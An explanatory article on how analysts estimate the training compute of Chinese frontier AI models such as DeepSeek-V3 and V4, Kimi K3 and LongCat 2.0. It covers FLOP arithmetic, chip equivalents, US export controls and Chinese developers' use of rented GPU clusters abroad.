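# How much compute trains China's frontier AI models, and how overseas GPU clusters affect the estimates

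## What training compute is and why Chinese firms rent chips abroad

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba rarely publish that number for their largest models, but they publish some of the facts behind it, and outsiders estimate the rest. Estimates that count only the chips inside China may be too low, because since 2025 press reports and US officials have said that Chinese companies trained some of these models in Malaysia, Thailand and other third countries. The chips used there came from Nvidia, the American firm whose processors dominate AI training.

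### What happens when a model trains

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is often a word or part of one. It calculates a probability for each possible next token from the preceding tokens, using adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has billions of them. Before training, the parameters are random and the predictions are useless. The training software compares the model's predictions on a stretch of real text with the tokens that actually follow. It then calculates which small change to each parameter would have made the correct tokens more probable, and makes those changes. Training a frontier model repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

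Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, so it is possible to count it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For each token, a parameter costs about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the software works out the correction, which makes six. (A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, and there only these active parameters count.)

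Training a toy model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 1 billion × 20 billion, or 1.2 × 10^20, FLOP of compute. How long that takes depends on the number of chips and their speed, which is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 as 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. One H100 would need about 34 hours at that speed, or about 84 hours at 40% of it, which is a more realistic assumption. A hundred H100s at 40% would finish in about 50 minutes, but the training compute would be the same.

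The 40% in this example is the utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful model calculations during training. Chips lose time waiting for data from their own memory and from other chips. In the benchmark tests that Blablová and Rahman cite, H100s reached only 70 to 75% of peak speed even on isolated matrix multiplication, the operation they handle best. A training run spread over thousands of chips loses more.

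Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count of them means little. Analysts therefore convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100. For the Nvidia chips that matter here, the conversion gives roughly these values:

| Chip | Generation | H100e | How it differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ampere (2020) | 0.3 | Nvidia's leading chip before the H100 |
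| A800 | Ampere | 0.3 | A100 with slower links to other chips, for China |
| H100 | Hopper (2022) | 1.0 | The yardstick |
| H800 | Hopper | 1.0 | H100 with slower links to other chips, for China |
| H20 | Hopper | 0.15 | Much slower arithmetic, for China |
| H200 | Hopper | 1.0 | H100 with more and faster memory |
| B200 | Blackwell (2024) | 2.3 | The generation after Hopper |

Converting chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e) can change the totals a great deal. Blablová and Rahman report estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s. A million H800s would equal a million H100e, but a million H20s would equal only 150,000. The measure doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, so an H800 counts the same as an H100 even though it is worse for large training runs.

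### A run's total and a country's capacity

Forecasters track training compute because developers have made models more capable mostly by training larger ones on more text, and both take more operations. Compute is a rough guide to capability, since better methods let later models do more with the same amount. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The largest training run it lists is for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or some four million times the compute of the toy model above.

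National chip stocks also interest forecasters, because they limit how much all of a country's developers can train models, run experiments and serve users in the coming months. News reports often confuse chip stocks with training compute. Training compute is the total number of operations used in a run, while a chip stock determines how many operations can be performed per second. To estimate the training compute a chip stock could supply, you need to know how long the chips run and at what utilisation. For instance, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, and with every chip on the same job, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about three weeks.

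In practice, a country never uses all its AI chips for one training run. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman examined the 400,000 Ascend chips that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, aimed to make that year. In theory, those chips could perform 10^28 FLOP in a year, twenty times the total used to train Grok 4. Blablová and Rahman still thought the chips unlikely to produce a leading model, because dozens of developers shared the supply, much of it went to running finished models for users, and large Huawei clusters had a record of poor utilisation. A country's stock of chips therefore sets an upper limit on any single run, but actual runs usually fall far below it. Inferring chip access from a completed run is more reliable, because a developer that finished a run of known size must have had the use of enough chips somewhere, though not necessarily in its own country.

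### Located, owned and used compute

Suppose that a Singaporean company operates a data centre in Malaysia with 10,000 B200s (about 23,000 H100e), and that a Chinese developer rents all of them for a year. This compute is Malaysia's by location, Singapore's by ownership and China's by use, because a Chinese firm decides what the chips work on. Located, owned and used compute are all legitimate ways to assign chips to a country, but mixing them can cause errors. A total that adds Malaysia's located compute to China's used compute counts these 10,000 chips twice, and a total of the chips that are located in China or owned by Chinese firms leaves them out, even if they trained a leading Chinese model.

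Used compute is the right count for estimating how large a model Chinese developers can train, but it is the hardest to observe because a rental contract leaves no building to photograph and no customs record in the customer's country. Rented access is also less durable than ownership. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, point out that cloud providers already meter their customers' usage and can in principle cut off access in real time. The Chinese firm in the example has 23,000 H100e only while the contract holds and the operator, or a government with power over the operator, allows access.

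### The controls on chip sales to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips American firms may sell to China. Its main measure is total processing performance: a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The A100, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, scores 4,992. The H100 scores about 15,800 and the B200 36,000. The controls on Nvidia's chips developed as follows, with the first two steps as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, recount them:

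- October 2022: BIS restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 and also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This removed the A100 and the H100. Nvidia replaced them with the A800 and H800, which passed because their links were slower.
- October 2023: BIS tightened the criteria and removed the A800 and H800 as well. The best Hopper chip that Nvidia could still sell to China was the H20, which it designed for the purpose.
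- April 2025: The US government told Nvidia that the H20, too, now needed a licence. As Nvidia (2025) disclosed to investors, the requirement covered sales to China and also sales to any company with a Chinese parent. Washington granted some licences in August 2025, which brought in only about $60 million of revenue.
- January 2026: BIS replaced its presumption of denial for the H200 with case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the ceiling at a score of 21,000, which admits the H200 and leaves out Blackwell. It limited shipments to China to half of a product's US volume, and required an independent American laboratory to test the chips before export. The route through the United States also allowed Washington to collect a 25% tariff.

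Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H200 terms would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. Deliveries fell far short of that for most of the year, partly because Beijing wants Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips and approves H200 imports case by case. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third fiscal quarter and announced on 17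 November that it would ship no more, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

### Why renting abroad became attractive

Chinese developers could never count on buying Blackwell chips during this period, and the chips they could buy were much less powerful. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300, a later Blackwell chip, has 23.6 times the processing performance of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200. Those ratios probably overstate the difference for training because they are based on the B300's 4-bit arithmetic, which is its fastest. At 16 bits, the B300 is still about 2.5 times as fast as an H200, which could shorten a five-month training run to two months.

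Domestic chips only partly filled the gap. Huawei reportedly made about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, each with less than 40% of an H100's 16-bit speed, and developers complained that the software was unstable. Blablová and Rahman found that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips to run finished models and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

A Chinese company could not solve the problem by opening a Malaysian subsidiary and buying the chips there. BIS applies a presumption of denial to any buyer whose parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer itself is, and the January 2026 rule kept that in place. Renting was another matter. The controls governed the movement of chips to a place or to a buyer, and when a Chinese customer logs in to a data centre in Malaysia, no chip moves and none changes hands. Del Sozzo and colleagues observe that the controls left users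 in China free to reach advanced chips through data centres elsewhere, and Tang and Tran describe such access as a path of least resistance. It also avoids Beijing's import approvals. (Since 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, chips for data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies need a US licence.)

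Tang and Tran note that owning hardware can be cheaper and more predictable than renting it, and they expected demand for American cloud services to fall if H200s became plentiful in China. But for most of 2026, H200s arrived in small numbers or not at all. Chinese developers could use Blackwell chips, the ones best suited to a frontier training run, only by buying from smugglers or by working in someone else's data centre abroad.

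## Estimating a model's training compute from its published size and data

Whether a Chinese developer needed a rented data centre in Malaysia to train a model depends first on how many operations the training took. For several large Chinese models, anyone can estimate this from two numbers that the developer has published:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Most bad estimates come from using the wrong parameter or token count, or from guessing one that the developer never published.

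### Where the six comes from

A language model consists mostly of matrices, which are grids of parameters. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers representing a token, x, by a matrix, W, to get a new list, y = Wx. The chip multiplies each parameter in W by one number in x and adds the product to a running total for one number in y, so each parameter takes two FLOP per token. Running tokens through all the layers this way is called the forward pass, and it is the only computation a finished model does when it answers a user.

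Training adds a backward pass, which starts from the error in the model's prediction and works back through the layers. It costs twice as much as the forward pass because the software has to calculate two things at each layer:

- How much the error would change if each parameter in W changed slightly. To find this, the software multiplies the error signal for each number in y by each number in x and adds the product to a total for the whole batch of tokens, which takes two FLOP per parameter.
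- How much the error would change if each number in x changed slightly. The layer before produced x, and it needs an error signal of its own. Calculating that signal means multiplying by W again in the other direction, for two more FLOP per parameter.

With the two from the forward pass, that makes six. By convention, analysts leave some of the chips' work out of this count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. DeepSeek did this when it trained V4, its 2026 model family, though *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company avoided repeating the compute-heavy steps. Repeated work takes chip time without training the model any further, so it lowers utilisation but leaves the training compute unchanged.

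### Why only the active parameters count

The rule assumes that every parameter works on every token, which isn't true of a mixture-of-experts model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has 93 layers, and 92 of them contain 896 small networks called experts. In each of these 92 layers, a router scores the experts for each token and sends it to the best 16. Two further experts process every token. The 880 experts the router doesn't choose do no arithmetic on that token in the forward pass. They do none in the backward pass either, because an expert learns only from the tokens the router sends it, as *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains.

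A model's total parameters therefore determine how much memory it needs, while its active parameters determine how much arithmetic it does. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) applies this distinction to LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion of them for an average token. With Meituan's stated 35 trillion training tokens, the rule gives about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Using total parameters instead would give 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 33 times too high.

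This mistake is easy to make because developers advertise the total parameter count. Kimi's launch post (2026) for K3 gives the total of 2.8 trillion several times, but not the number of active parameters.

### Estimates for five models

The table below applies the rule to five models. The inputs for Kimi K2, K3's predecessor, come from Moonshot's report *Kimi K2* (2025), those for the two V4 models from *DeepSeek-V4*, and those for LongCat from Cunningham. The last column shows the factor by which the estimate would be too high if it used total parameters.

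| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Error from using the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 18× |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 31× |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 22× |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 33× |
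| LongCat 2.0 | 1.6 trillion | about 48 billion | over 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | 33× |

Using total parameters also distorts comparisons between models, because the error varies from one to another. It would make K2's training run look about one and a half times as large as V3's, when K2's was slightly smaller.

The V4-Flash row shows that a newer, better model can take less compute to train, so age and quality are unreliable guides to compute. DeepSeek trained Flash on more than twice as many tokens as V3, but Flash uses so few parameters per token that its run took about a quarter less compute. In DeepSeek's internal tests, Flash's base version still beat V3.2's on most benchmarks, although V3.2 is a later model than V3 and has the same 37 billion active parameters.

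A published token count may also cover only part of a model's training. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training K2 further, on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. The rule gives 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP for that stage. K2 had already taken 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the total for K2.5 is about 5.9 × 10^24. The total is the right figure for comparing K2.5 with a model trained from scratch, but an estimate of what chips Moonshot had during the K2.5 run needs the figure for that stage alone.

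### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts only computation that involves parameters. Its largest omission is attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. In standard attention, the model compares a list of numbers for the current token with a similar list for every earlier token, then adds up information from those tokens, giving more weight to closer matches. These calculations use no parameters, and the amount of work grows with the length of the text.

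K3's published design lets us estimate how much compute attention adds. Only 24 of its 93 layers use standard attention, and each of these has 96 attention heads that work in parallel on lists of 128 numbers. For each earlier token, a head performs 128 multiplications and 128 additions to compare the lists, then the same number again to collect the information, for a total of 512 FLOP. Including the backward pass triples that to about 1,500. Over all the heads and layers, each earlier token requires about 3.5 million FLOP. In a text of 8,192 tokens, the average token has about 4,100 tokens before it, so attention adds roughly 1.5 × 10^10 FLOP per token. The calculations with K3's parameters take 6 × 104 billion, or 6.2 × 10^11, FLOP per token, so attention adds about 2%.

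Attention adds a larger share of compute when the training texts are longer. *Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation* (Rots, 2026) rebuilds the model's design in code from Moonshot's technical report and lists four training stages, with texts of up to 8,000, 64,000, 256,000 and a million tokens. By the same calculation, attention would add about 19% at 64,000 tokens and 75% at 256,000. At a million, it would take three times as much compute as everything the rule counts. The effect on the total depends on how Moonshot divided the training tokens among the stages. If 1% of them came in million-token texts, attention in those texts would add 3% to the compute for the whole run, and if 10% did, it would add 30%. Developers usually keep the longest-text stage short because it takes so much compute, so the lower figure is probably closer.

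K3's other 69 layers use a form of attention that needs less compute, and the amount per token stays the same however long the text is. In older designs, compute per token depended more on length. DeepSeek reports that when generating text with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs only 27% as many operations per token as V3.2, even though it has more active parameters. V4-Pro's parameters alone take about 98 billion FLOP per token (two per parameter, because generation has no backward pass), so V3.2 must need at least roughly 360 billion. V3.2's parameters account for only 74 billion of that, so an estimate based on parameters would miss about four-fifths of its compute at that length.

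Cunningham lists routing, embeddings and communication among the other omissions. None of them changes the total much:

- Routing takes little arithmetic. The routers in K3 hold about 0.6 billion parameters between them, under 1% of the active total. Sending tokens to experts on different chips does take time, but that lowers utilisation and adds no FLOP.
- Embeddings push the estimate slightly the other way. The model turns each incoming token into a list of numbers by looking up a row in a table, which involves no multiplication. K3's table has about 1.1 billion parameters, so the rule counts about 1% too much.
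- Some developers train extra modules. DeepSeek and Meituan both taught their models to predict several tokens ahead, and the additional parts take some operations that the headline parameter count may not include.

An estimate based on pre-training tokens also omits post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions and solves problems. Developers rarely publish token counts for this stage. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine specialised versions of K3 during post-training and combined them into one.

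When a model's size and token count are both public, the rule's estimate of pre-training compute is probably accurate to within 20% either way, provided that those inputs are right. Apart from attention over very long texts, the known omissions come to a few percent each and partly cancel out. Cunningham calls the result an order-of-magnitude estimate, which seems too modest for such models.

### Which inputs an outsider can check

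When a developer releases a model's weights, which are the trained values of its parameters, outsiders can check the total parameter count by counting them. They can also calculate the number of active parameters from the design details that come with the weights.

Moonshot's model card for K3, also titled *Kimi K3*, has nearly everything needed for the estimate. Each layer has 896 experts, and each expert consists of three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072, or 33 million parameters. There are 92 such layers, so these experts hold about 2.72 trillion parameters. The whole model has 2.78 trillion, which leaves about 55 billion for the parts that process every token. Each token also passes through 16 of the 896 experts in each layer, which adds 16 × 92 × 33 million, or about 49 billion. Each token therefore uses about 104 billion parameters, which matches the figure on the card.

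Rots did this in full detail and got 2.778 trillion total and 104.108 billion active parameters. Moonshot's report gives 2.78 trillion and 104.2 billion. The two counts are not fully independent, because Rots worked from that report and had to fill in nine settings that its summary table does not specify. But anyone who runs the model can see which parameters it uses, so Moonshot could hardly misstate the active count by much without someone noticing.

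Checking the parameter count matters because informed guesses can be far off. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumed that K3 had 65 billion active parameters. With 35 trillion training tokens, that would put its training compute at 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a third below the estimate from the true parameter count.

LongCat is harder to check because the number of parameters it uses varies between 33 billion and 56 billion depending on the input. The average of 48 billion therefore depends on the text as well as the model's design. Someone with the weights could measure the average on sample text, but the average on Meituan's training text may have been different. The rule gives 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP at 33 billion parameters and 1.2 × 10^25 at 56 billion, and these figures bound the error from using the wrong average.

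No comparable check exists for the token counts in the table, which are the developers' own figures. A model's weights take up the same space whether it was trained on one trillion tokens or fifty trillion, and nobody has a reliable way to infer the number from them. Outsiders can't repeat the training run because developers don't release their training data. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that Moonshot published K3's weights and code but only a description of how it collected the data.

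There is no particular reason to think those counts are false. A developer might want to understate its tokens to look efficient or overstate them to look like a serious competitor, and it's hard to say which motive is stronger. A more common problem is ambiguity about what was counted. The rule uses the number of tokens the model processed, including repeats, but a developer may state the size of its text collection instead. If the model went through a 20-trillion-token collection one and a half times, the right input is 30 trillion. Rounding matters less. Meituan's "more than 35 trillion" could mean 35.1 or 35.9, a difference of about 2%.

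When a developer also publishes how many chips it used and for how long, outsiders can estimate compute from those figures and compare the result with the estimate from model size and data. To hide a false token count, the developer would also have to falsify its hardware figures to match.

### Kimi K3 and the missing token count

K3 is the most capable of the models discussed here, and its training compute is the hardest to estimate. Its active parameter count is well established, but Moonshot doesn't give a token count in the launch post, on the model card or in the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Cunningham wrote within days of the report's release that Moonshot had not disclosed the training data. Cunningham's estimate uses LongCat's 35 trillion tokens as a working assumption.

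With that assumption, the rule gives 6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion, or 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Cunningham gives 2.4 × 10^25, about 10% more, and doesn't explain the difference. The rule would produce that figure if K3 had 114 billion active parameters or 38.5 trillion training tokens. Cunningham may have added an allowance for attention, or made a mistake. Cunningham also describes K3's compute as slightly more than twice LongCat's, which fits 2.2 × 10^25 better than 2.4 × 10^25.

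In any case, the uncertainty about tokens is much larger than 10%:

| Assumed training tokens | K3's training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 190 |
| 35 trillion | 2.2 × 10^25 | 340 |
| 60 trillion | 3.7 × 10^25 | 580 |

The ratios of tokens to active parameters in the last column are a reason to take the high case seriously. DeepSeek trained V3 on 400 tokens per active parameter and Moonshot trained K2 on about 480, while V4-Pro and LongCat were both trained on around 700. At 35 trillion tokens, K3 would have had a lower ratio than any of them. At K2's ratio, it would have used 50 trillion tokens and 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

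On the other hand, developers don't seem to set token counts in proportion to active parameters. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash and V4-Pro on almost the same number of tokens, although Pro has nearly four times as many active parameters. This suggests that DeepSeek used roughly all its good text for both models. The three 2026 models in the earlier table were all trained on 32 to 35 trillion tokens, and Moonshot was probably drawing on similar material, so 35 trillion is a reasonable central guess. A count as low as 20 trillion looks less likely, because Moonshot would then have added little to the 15.5 trillion it used for K2 a year earlier, while its competitors doubled theirs.

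Moonshot claims that K3 has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of K2, but this doesn't help narrow the range, because it describes how much capability K3's design gets from each operation, not how many operations the run used. At 35 trillion tokens, K3 took about seven times the compute of K2.

A reasonable estimate for K3's pre-training is therefore 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 1.2 to 3.7 × 10^25 for use in further calculations. The range reflects a judgement about which token counts are plausible. It isn't a 90% interval, because nobody has measured how often such guesses are right. The worst mistake would be to use K3's total parameters with 35 trillion tokens, which would give 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP, well above this range and more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

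## Checking the estimate against chips and time

The arithmetic in a training run has to happen on real chips over a real stretch of time, which gives a second way to estimate the total:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Developers that publish hardware figures often combine the first two terms into chip-hours. For example, a thousand chips running for ten hours use 10,000 chip-hours.

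On its own, this method is usually less accurate than counting parameters and tokens. A chip's peak speed is public, but developers seldom publish utilisation, and assuming 40% for a run that achieved 20% doubles the estimate. The method works better as a check on published figures. If a developer has published a model's size, token count and chip-hours, an outsider can calculate the compute from the size and token count, divide it by what the chips could have done at peak speed in that time, and see whether the resulting utilisation is plausible. Analysts typically assume 30 to 40% for a large run. A result of 90% would suggest that the developer used more chip-hours or fewer tokens than it reported, while 5% would suggest the opposite or a badly run cluster.

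### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published everything this test needs for V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a cluster of 2,048 H800s and a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The total leaves out earlier research and experiments. (The widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is just these hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2, so it isn't separate evidence.)

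At the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the test goes:

- 2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds = 1.0 × 10^10 chip-seconds
- 1.0 × 10^10 chip-seconds × 989 trillion FLOP/s = 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP at peak speed
- 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (from V3's size and tokens) ÷ 9.9 × 10^24 = 33% utilisation

Strictly, the 14.8 trillion tokens belong to pre-training alone, so the fairer comparison uses only the 2.664 million pre-training hours. That gives 35%.

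Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares with V3, shows that this is an ordinary result. Meta trained Llama on about 15.6 trillion tokens in 30.84 million H100 hours, and all 405 billion of its parameters are active. The rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also 35% of the chips' peak output over those hours.

Some people doubted DeepSeek's figures because V3 performed about as well as Llama with about 11 times fewer GPU-hours. V3's design explains most of that gap, because it required 11 to 12 times less arithmetic. DeepSeek's chips were no more productive than Meta's. The doubters would have had a much better case if DeepSeek's hours had implied 80% utilisation.

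Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* runs the same test in reverse. Assuming 35% utilisation, it estimates that V3's training needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips, compared with the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. The formula gives a run of 44 to 55 days for that range, and DeepSeek's own figures imply 54. The agreement is reassuring about the method, but it adds no new evidence about V3 because the test relies on the same published figures.

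The choice of peak speed matters because DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H800 performs twice as fast as 16-bit. Measured against the 8-bit peak, the same chips could have done 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and the utilisation halves to about 17%. Either percentage is fine for comparing runs measured the same way. However, multiplying a typical 16-bit utilisation, such as 35%, by an 8-bit peak gives too high an estimate. For V3, the result would be 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice the true figure.

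Training in 8-bit also makes the test slightly less strict, because chips that do much of their work at the faster rate could exceed the usual range for 16-bit runs. The H800's slow links to other chips have the opposite effect, since a mixture-of-experts model sends a lot of data between chips. DeepSeek designed its software to hide most of that delay by having the chips calculate while data was in transit. If these effects roughly cancelled out, we would expect a result close to Llama's, which is about what we see.

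### LongCat 2.0

Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is a more interesting test because Meituan says it used no Nvidia chips. At the model's launch in June 2026, the company said it had trained it from scratch on 50,000 domestic chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Meituan didn't name the supplier, but it said it had used Huawei's software for communication between chips, according to Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, so the chips were almost certainly Huawei's Ascends.

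The best-known estimate of the run comes from Cunningham, and it mixes Meituan's figures with assumptions:

| Figure | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50,000 domestic accelerators | Meituan | Its own statement |
| More than 35 trillion tokens, about 48 billion active parameters | Meituan | Its own statement |
| Less memory per chip than an H800 | Meituan | Its own statement |
| Ascend 910B or similar chip | Cunningham | Inferred from the memory limit |
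| 30% utilisation while training | Cunningham | Huawei's result for an earlier run on about 6,000 Ascends |
| 40 to 75% of the time spent making progress | Cunningham | Assumption about failures and restarts |
| About 1.7 million accelerator-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips | Cunningham | Calculated from the rows above |

The 33 days is an estimate, since Cunningham notes that Meituan hasn't published the run's duration or utilisation. The assumption about lost time alone could nearly double it, because a cluster that makes progress 40% of the time needs almost twice as long as one that makes progress 75% of the time.

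Meituan did, however, publish a figure that gives an approximate duration. 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, reports that the cluster processed more than a trillion tokens a day when running steadily. At that rate, 35 trillion tokens take at most 35 days, or 1.75 million accelerator-days on 50,000 chips. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's own account, says the run took "more than a month". Cunningham's assumptions give nearly the same result, which makes them more credible taken together. The true total may be somewhat higher, because Meituan also says software improvements raised utilisation 1.5-fold, and if some of that gain came during the run, the early weeks were slower.

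We can also use the daily figure to estimate each chip's throughput without assuming a utilisation rate. Training on a trillion tokens a day takes 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 67 trillion FLOP/s per chip across 50,000 chips. DeepSeek's H800s averaged about 340 trillion FLOP/s while pre-training V3, so Meituan needed roughly five domestic chips to do the work of one H800.

#### What the memory limit reveals

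Meituan said that memory was the run's main bottleneck and that each accelerator had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham uses this to rule out Huawei's newer chips. The Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes and the 950 series has 112 to 144, while the older 910B has 64.

Meituan's statement about memory may not rule out the 910C, which consists of two pieces of silicon with 64 gigabytes each. The statement would be true of a 910C if Meituan counted each piece as one accelerator. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* notes that other observers identify the chip as the 910C partly on the basis of 64 gigabytes per piece.

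Judging by utilisation, Meituan more likely used 50,000 910Bs, or about 25,000 910Cs counted as 50,000 accelerators, than 50,000 complete 910Cs. A 910B has a bit less than 40% of an H100's 16-bit speed, so 67 trillion FLOP/s per accelerator would be at least 17% utilisation. That is low but believable for a cluster this large, and it lies within the range that Cunningham's two assumptions together imply (12 to 23%). Cunningham equates 16,000 910Cs with 5,000 to 5,500 Blackwell chips at 16 bits, which puts one 910C at roughly 700 to 770 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, 50,000 complete 910Cs would have run at only about 9% utilisation. The two likelier clusters would have nearly the same total speed, so the choice between them hardly affects the compute estimate.

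Some outside evidence supports the claim that the chips were domestic. Unemployment Labs looked for traces of Nvidia hardware in LongCat's weights and found none, although it found them in most of the other Chinese models it examined with the same method.

#### Catching errors in units

Rough arithmetic like this also helps catch mistakes in reports. BestHub's *Beyond DeepSeek V4* puts Meituan's cluster at 5 to 6 million cards. Training LongCat over a month would have used less than 0.2% of such a cluster's peak speed. Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand, so the figure is probably a mistranslation of 50,000 to 60,000. Shen quotes Meituan itself describing clusters of "tens of thousands of AI ASIC superpods", but a superpod is a group of up to 48 machines, so Meituan must mean tens of thousands of chips.

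An early version of the model card, *LongCat-2.0*, says that pre-training took "millions of accelerator-hours". Even at 100% utilisation, 910Bs would need about 7 million hours for 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and at a realistic level around 40 million. That is consistent with the model card only if "millions" means tens of millions.

### Which chips trained DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek has been less open about V4 than about V3, which has led to a long argument about whether it trained V4 on Huawei chips or on Nvidia's restricted Blackwells. The V3 report gives the GPU-hours in its abstract, while the abstract and introduction of *DeepSeek-V4* give parameters and tokens but not GPU-hours, so nobody can run the same test from them.

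Much of the disagreement is over what "training" means. When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend platform, and Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would support it. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of V4's training. Cunningham points out that Huawei's statement didn't specify a stage. "Training" could mean pre-training, which accounts for most of the compute, or post-training, much of which consists of having the model generate answers and scoring them. Shen says DeepSeek used domestic chips for V4-Pro only to run the finished model.

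In June, headlines that Huawei chips had trained or refined DeepSeek's model added to the confusion. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that the headlines referred to a separate project, in which a team led by Huawei, not DeepSeek, trained the published V4-Pro further on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. This is some evidence about Huawei's hardware but none about how DeepSeek made V4. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, adds that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training, though they had done well at running finished models.

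#### Liang's 16,000 Huawei chips

According to a transcript leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors at a private meeting that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei Ascend accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips. Cunningham finds the four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models, but estimates that in large training runs a GB300, one of Nvidia's best Blackwell chips, does the work of eight to ten Ascends. By that estimate, DeepSeek's allocation would equal only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s for training.

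Even so, it would have been enough to train V4. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could finish a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. At the same speed per chip, 16,000 chips would need about 62 days for V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, with a range of roughly 40 to 185. So the number of chips doesn't rule out that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei hardware.

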